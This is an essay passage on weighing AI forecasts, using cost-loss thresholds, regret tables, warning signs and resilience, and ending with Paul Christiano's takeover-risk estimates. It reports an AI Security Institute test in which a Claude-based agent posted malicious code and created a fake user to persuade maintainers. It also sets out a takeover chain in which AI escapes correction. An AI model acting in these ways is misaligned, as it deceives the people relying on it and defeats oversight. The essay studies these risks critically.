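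The forecasters get different dates for the superhuman researcher from different methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027, while extending employees' reports of their own uplift gives mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from running the full model and keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate. But the model had assigned a very low probability to such a large speedup. This suggests that the model may be wrong, in which case its few matching runs are a poor guide to what comes next. The forecasters list possible faults in the model but haven't settled on one.

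Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks that many people are reacting now to evidence they should have taken into account months ago, and that some are overreacting.

### How far early accuracy carries

Kokotajlo's method is to write a detailed forecast, wait, check whether events are roughly on track, and then adjust the speed. In August he judged that they were on track but somewhat slow. AI 2027 forecast OpenAI's revenue to within about 10% when most forecasters were far too low. This is a good argument for his approach, because it suggests that the authors understand something about AI that others don't, and that understanding could help them predict later links in the chain too. Giving them no credit for it would mean ignoring evidence.

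How much a good early record should raise our confidence in AI 2027's later predictions depends on what they have in common with the early ones. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the forecasters understand AI unusually well, and the chance of an early record this good is 60% if they do and 30% if they don't. The record then raises the probability that they understand AI unusually well to 67%. Now suppose the probability that automated research leads quickly to superintelligence is 50% if they understand AI this well and 20% if they don't. Our probability for this later prediction rises from 35% to 40%. These numbers are invented, but the effect will usually be modest, because a good early record supports the later predictions only through our trust in the forecasters.

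We can test whether an early result directly supports a later link by asking whether someone who rejects that link would have predicted the same result. AI 2027 correctly described mid-2025 as a time when companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants but few people used them. Someone who expects AI progress to stop in 2028 could easily have made the same prediction, so this success is almost no evidence about superintelligence.

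The same test applies to METR's study. Tadepalli points out that people who doubt superintelligence is near often accept that AI will automate AI research. They think progress will then stall because AI needs data from other fields, which takes time to collect. Both sides would expect faster research at Anthropic, so it supports the third link but not the fourth. Better evidence for the fourth would be an AI trained mainly to do AI research that also improved quickly at work where no computer can check the answer.

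We can check the political links against early results instead of relying on invented numbers. In the story, the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a priority by mid-2026. In their August review, Lifland and colleagues found no sign that this had happened. Leading American companies also had weaker security than the story assumed, and the authors called their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error. They did better on the gap between Chinese and American models, which was about four months by one measure, against roughly six in the story. But that gap mostly reflects capability, and their skill at forecasting capability hadn't carried over to forecasting how a government would respond.

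## Deciding whether a prediction is firm enough to act on

After auditing a scenario such as *AI 2027*, a reader still has to decide what to do about it, and that decision depends on more than the scenario's probability. People insure their houses against fires they don't expect to have, and they leave many likely problems alone because fixing them would be more trouble than the problems themselves.

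### Probability, cost and avoidable loss

Weather forecasters use a simple rule for this, which Palmer and Richardson (2014) explain in *Decisions, decisions…!*. Suppose bad weather has a probability *p* and would cost someone a loss *L*, which they can prevent by spending *C* beforehand. They should act when *pL* is greater than *C*, or in other words when:

p > C / L

If protection costs a tenth of the loss, it is worth buying when the probability of that loss is above 10%. The loss can include human suffering if someone is willing to put a number on it. Most precautions prevent only part of the harm, so the loss should include only the harm that the precaution would prevent.

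Grumm's *Using Ensemble Prediction Systems for Decision Support Activities* describes an institution in Pennsylvania that expected three to five inches of snow one night in December 2008. Closing for the day would have cost it over $1 million, so it spent $3,000–4,000 on overtime to stay open. Only about an inch fell, and the forecaster felt he had failed. But even a 4% chance of heavy snow would have meant an expected loss of $40,000 without the overtime, ten times what the overtime cost.

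The same rule can count against acting on a very likely prediction. Suppose a company plans to have AI translate its catalog for $200,000. It is 95% sure that the price will fall by two-thirds within a year, which would save it about $133,000 if it waited. But waiting the year would also lose it $300,000 in foreign sales. The expected saving is about $127,000, so the company shouldn't wait. Even if the price were certain to fall, the lost sales would exceed the saving.

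An unlikely prediction can be worth acting on. In the invented figures, mass unemployment by 2030 had a probability of 5%. Suppose a US state could spend $4 million to prepare its benefits system for a sudden surge in claims, and that this would prevent $400 million of harm from late payments if mass unemployment came. The expected benefit is 5% of $400 million, or $20 million, which is five times the cost, even though the state will probably never need the extra capacity.

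The state can work this out only if the forecaster publishes a probability. "AI won't cause mass unemployment by 2030" could mean a risk of 0.1% or 20%. Palmer and Richardson compared single predictions of rain with probability forecasts for Europe in the summer of 2014. For people whose precautions were very cheap or very expensive compared with the loss they would prevent, the single predictions were no more useful than knowing how often it usually rains.

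### When the exact probability matters

Nobody can defend a probability of exactly 5% for mass unemployment by 2030, so we should check whether the decision changes across the plausible range. The table uses a range of 2% to 20% and invented costs for three things a state might do.

| Action | Cost | Loss it would prevent | Act above | At 2% | At 5% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the benefits system | $4 million | $400 million | 1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
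| Start a large retraining program | $100 million | $1 billion | 10% | No | No | Yes |
| Forbid companies to replace staff with AI | $3 billion | $10 billion | 30% | No | No | No |

The state can enlarge the benefits system and reject the ban without settling how likely mass unemployment is. A better forecast would help it decide only on the retraining program. We should vary the other numbers too, since they are often just as uncertain. If retraining prevented only half as much loss, the probability of mass unemployment would have to be above 20% to justify the program.

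### Actions that work in many futures

Sometimes a chain of guesses is so uncertain that even a range of probabilities is hard to defend. *Robust decision making*, in that case, means looking for an action that does acceptably well in every plausible future, even if it isn't the best one in the most likely future. One way to compare actions is by their *regret*, which is how much worse an action turns out than the best available action would have been.

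The table shows the regret, in millions of dollars, for three options open to a hospital that heard Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists. The numbers are again invented.

| Option | AI replaces radiologists | AI assists radiologists | AI turns out to be useless | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training radiologists | 0 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Train them as before | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
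| Train them to do other medical work too | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Broader training has the smallest worst-case regret, and the hospital can choose it without deciding how likely each future is. But this method gives a far-fetched future as much weight as a likely one. If the hospital were 95% sure that AI would be useless, training radiologists as before would be better on average.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, recommends that governments make investments that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. These include technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. The larger benefits system is similar, since it would also help after an ordinary financial crisis.

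### Waiting, and choosing a warning sign

Waiting makes sense when it costs little and we expect to learn something. Suppose the state expects to know much more about AI and jobs in two years. The new evidence has a 20% chance of raising the probability of mass unemployment from 5% to 25%, and an 80% chance of lowering it to zero. Starting the retraining program at that point rather than now would cost $130 million instead of $100 million.

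Starting now costs $100 million. Never starting means an expected loss of $50 million (a 5% chance of losing $1 billion). If the state waits and starts only after bad news, its expected cost is $26 million (a 20% chance of spending $130 million). But this assumes that a late program works as well as an early one. If it prevented only half the loss, it wouldn't be worth starting even after bad news, and waiting would be no better than never starting.

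*Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (2020) extends the cost-loss rule to the choice between acting on a forecast now and waiting for the next one. Whether to wait depends on the benefit of deciding early and on how much the forecast is likely to change. In tests on simulated temperature forecasts, calculating the probabilities of forecast changes led to better decisions than three simpler methods.

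Someone who waits also needs to decide in advance what would make them act. Otherwise, they can easily explain away each piece of bad news. With a chain prediction, they can commit to acting once a particular link is confirmed. We can use the invented figures from the unemployment chain to calculate how the probability of mass unemployment rises as each link is confirmed.

| Latest link to hold | Probability of mass unemployment by 2030 |
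|---|---|
| None yet | 5% |
| AI can do a large share of office work | 8% |
| It does so reliably and cheaply | 12% |
| Employers use it widely | 25% |
| They cut staff | 46% |

The retraining program is worth its cost once the probability passes 10%, so the state should plan to start it when AI does office work reliably and cheaply, which is when that happens. The ban is worth it only above 30%, and the probability doesn't get that high until employers are already cutting staff. Someone also has to be able to observe whether the link has occurred, so the state should name the survey or test it will use.

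The warning must leave enough time to act. We add up the time needed to notice that the link has held, agree on a response and carry it out, then compare the total with the time left before the harm. Suppose mass layoffs would come 18 months after AI becomes reliable and cheap. If the survey takes three months, the legislature nine and setting up the program twelve, the response arrives six months late. The state could watch for an earlier link, but the probability would then be only 8%, too low to justify the full program. It would do better to pass the law now, with funding that starts only when the link holds, because the response would then take 15 months.

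The RAND report similarly suggests that governments base economic policies on observed effects such as job losses, but build the means to respond beforehand, because retraining programs and benefit systems take years of legislation and administration. For security, it recommends acting on demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it yet.

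The report gives reasons for caution about automatic "trip wires", however. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that researchers expected to last for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. It is hard to predict which milestone will matter or what the right response will be. This uncertainty is a good reason not to make a burdensome ban automatic, but a weaker reason not to automate a small, reversible step. For burdensome steps, the state can commit to a formal review by a fixed date.

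### Whether to act on a weak model

titotal found errors in AI 2027's timeline model. He also showed six curves that each arguably fit METR's data, with predictions for the arrival of a superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never. He doesn't mind rough models as an exercise, but he objects to people basing life decisions on them. He advises choosing plans that would still work under extreme uncertainty about AI, and avoiding actions that would backfire badly if the forecast were wrong.

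A defender of the forecast, who works on AI governance, replied that doing nothing is also a bet. Someone who stays in the same job because they don't trust any forecast is still relying on the job continuing to exist. The defender looked for decisions based on short timelines and found that people had moved into AI safety work, saved more, or put off a doctorate, a house or children. Most of these seemed reasonable hedges that wouldn't ruin anyone if AI progressed slowly.

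The defender also doubted that a robust plan always exists. Someone in AI policy should probably join a government now if AGI is a few years away, but should spend years building expertise first if it is thirty years away. A compromise between the two could work poorly in both cases.

Even if we have to bet, a bad model can be worse than none. The economist Paul Samuelson's textbook repeatedly projected that Soviet output would overtake American output, and a reader who planned around that would have done better to ignore it. Others in the debate suggested using many different models, including some in which progress stalls, and giving AI 2027's model very little weight.

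The cost-loss rule settles part of this dispute. A weak model can show that a risk isn't negligible, which is enough to justify a cheap precaution. If saving an extra three months' pay is worthwhile at any probability above 2%, it hardly matters whether the true figure is 10% or 40%. But titotal is right that a weak model can't justify an action that makes sense only if the model's date is right, such as spending a pension early because the model predicts the world will end in 2030. His own advice also requires a rough forecast, because we can't tell which plans are robust without deciding which futures are plausible.

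### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for viewing AI as a "normal technology", want society to rely less on predicting or controlling the most advanced models. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the term doesn't mean unimportant. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they and a colleague argue that people and organizations change slowly, which limits how fast AI can transform society. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want many kinds of defense in addition to making the models themselves safe, and say that resilience "must become central".

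Resilience means limiting damage and recovering from it. A hospital that keeps offline backups and can run on paper for a week will cope better with a cyberattack, whether the attacker is a criminal, a government or an AI agent. It will also cope better with a failed software update, so these preparations are useful even if every prediction about AI attacks is wrong.

Several defenses can also protect people when any one of them fails. If three independent defenses each stop 70% of attacks, 2.7% get past all three (0.3³). But if all three run on the same vulnerable software, one flaw could defeat them all, much as a shutdown at TSMC would affect nearly every AI company.

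Resilience is a strong response to harms that society can survive and repair. It is weaker against an AI that could overpower every institution at once, because nobody would then be able to recover. Narayanan (2026) acknowledges a limit of this kind in *What will be left for us to work on?* He considers the normal-technology view correct unless the trend breaks, for example because AI starts improving itself. He and his colleagues plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended AI research, partly to get an early warning. In their first tests it couldn't, and expert reviewers rejected the AI agents' papers.

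### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, later led AI safety at a US government institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. On 9 November 2026, he opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and running the world as humans do now, with no person able to stop them. He thinks many people would probably die.

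*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports what Christiano meant by "high". In *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel figures for the coming year.

| Period | Assumption | Risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | AI develops as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Three years | Governments slow it down | Lower, but still "exceptionally high" |
| One year | None stated | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
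| One year | Developers take no precautions that slow them much | Significantly more than 10% |

Christiano sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if there is no slowdown. If a takeover requires superintelligence, he must think a takeover would follow it well over 30% of the time. Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10% covered the whole period to 2070, so Christiano is far more worried than Carlsmith about the near future.

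The claim is a chain of three steps, in which AI becomes much better than people at almost everything, pursues goals that people didn't intend, and escapes correction long enough to take control. The evidence is strongest for the early steps. AI is improving quickly, especially at mathematics and programming, and it has sometimes pursued a goal in ways that nobody wanted. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes an example that Christiano used, from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to complete a task, then created a fake user to persuade the software's maintainers that the code was reasonable. This behavior is worrying, but it is far from defeating governments, and nobody has observed the last step.

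*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. He says that unsophisticated intruders recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. If a company later slowed down because its AI looked dangerous, a rival could steal its methods and continue. Better security would therefore keep that option open. He says he is speaking as a private citizen and admits that few people share his view.

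Better security is easy to justify even if the risk of takeover is tiny, because it protects trade secrets and makes it harder for hostile governments to steal powerful models. The pause requires much greater sacrifices, so the case for it depends more on the probability of takeover.

Suppose a takeover would kill one person in ten, or about 800 million people. If we value preventing a death at $1 million, far less than US regulators typically do, the loss is $800 trillion. Suppose also that a year's pause costs $1 trillion in delayed benefits and removes a tenth of the risk. The pause is then worthwhile if the risk without it is above 1.25%. At Christiano's 10%, the expected benefit is eight times the cost. At 0.5%, it is less than half the cost. The share of the risk that the pause removes matters just as much as the probability. If the pause removed only a hundredth of the risk, even a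 10% risk wouldn't justify it.

Waiting for a clearer warning may not work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as saying that we urgently need to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government is three, six or twelve months away. If fixing security takes up to a year, six months' warning could be too little. Christiano also doubts that companies and governments would notice the danger in time. Automated AI research would be an earlier sign, but in AI 2027 less than a year passes between automated programming and superintelligence. These short timelines are a reason to start the security work now, even for someone who wants more evidence before supporting a pause.

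### Can a vast harm justify anything?

If the possible loss is large enough, multiplying it by even a tiny probability gives a huge number. The RAND report warns that this reasoning can justify almost any spending on precautions. Precautions also have downsides that are easy to overlook. Strict rules can favor large companies over new ones, hold back defensive uses of AI, and deter people from attempting inventions, a loss nobody can count.

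Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem *Pascal's mugging*. In Nick Bostrom's telling, an unarmed mugger promises Pascal an enormous reward the next day in exchange for his wallet. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make the deal look worthwhile.

Christiano's argument differs from the mugger's because he gives reasons for a probability of around 10%, and he doesn't raise the stakes whenever someone doubts him. The rule doesn't justify every precaution, since the pause in the example above failed it at 0.5%. The objection is strongest when we also count all the people who might live in future centuries, because the rule could then justify almost anything. A decision that depends on counting them deserves more suspicion than one that is already worthwhile for people alive today.

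Precautions can also cause vast harm. Pausing AI development might let a less careful developer take the lead or delay treatments for deadly diseases. We therefore have to estimate the net change in risk. A vague fear of catastrophe isn't enough, because we could invent an equally vague fear about the precaution. Precautions against AI takeover also compete for limited money with precautions against pandemics and nuclear war.

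The remaining objection is that Christiano's probability is disputed. We can give his view some weight without accepting it. If we think there is a 20% chance that the risk is 10%, and an 80% chance that it is 0.5%, our own estimate is 2.4%, which is still above the 1.25% needed to justify the pause. But out of hundreds of experts, we are most likely to hear about those with the most alarming numbers, so we should look at what equally well-informed people think before choosing the weight.

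The right threshold for a public warning may be higher than the one for quietly improving security. Roulston and Smith (2004) showed that when false alarms make people less likely to follow weather warnings, it can be better to warn only at a probability above *C/L*. If nothing happens by November 2029, Christiano's three-year claim could make people trust later warnings less, even though events with a 50% chance often don't happen. His claim about superintelligence can be checked earlier. If companies don't slow down and there is still no superintelligence by November 2027, that will count only slightly against him, because he gave that outcome about a two-thirds chance.
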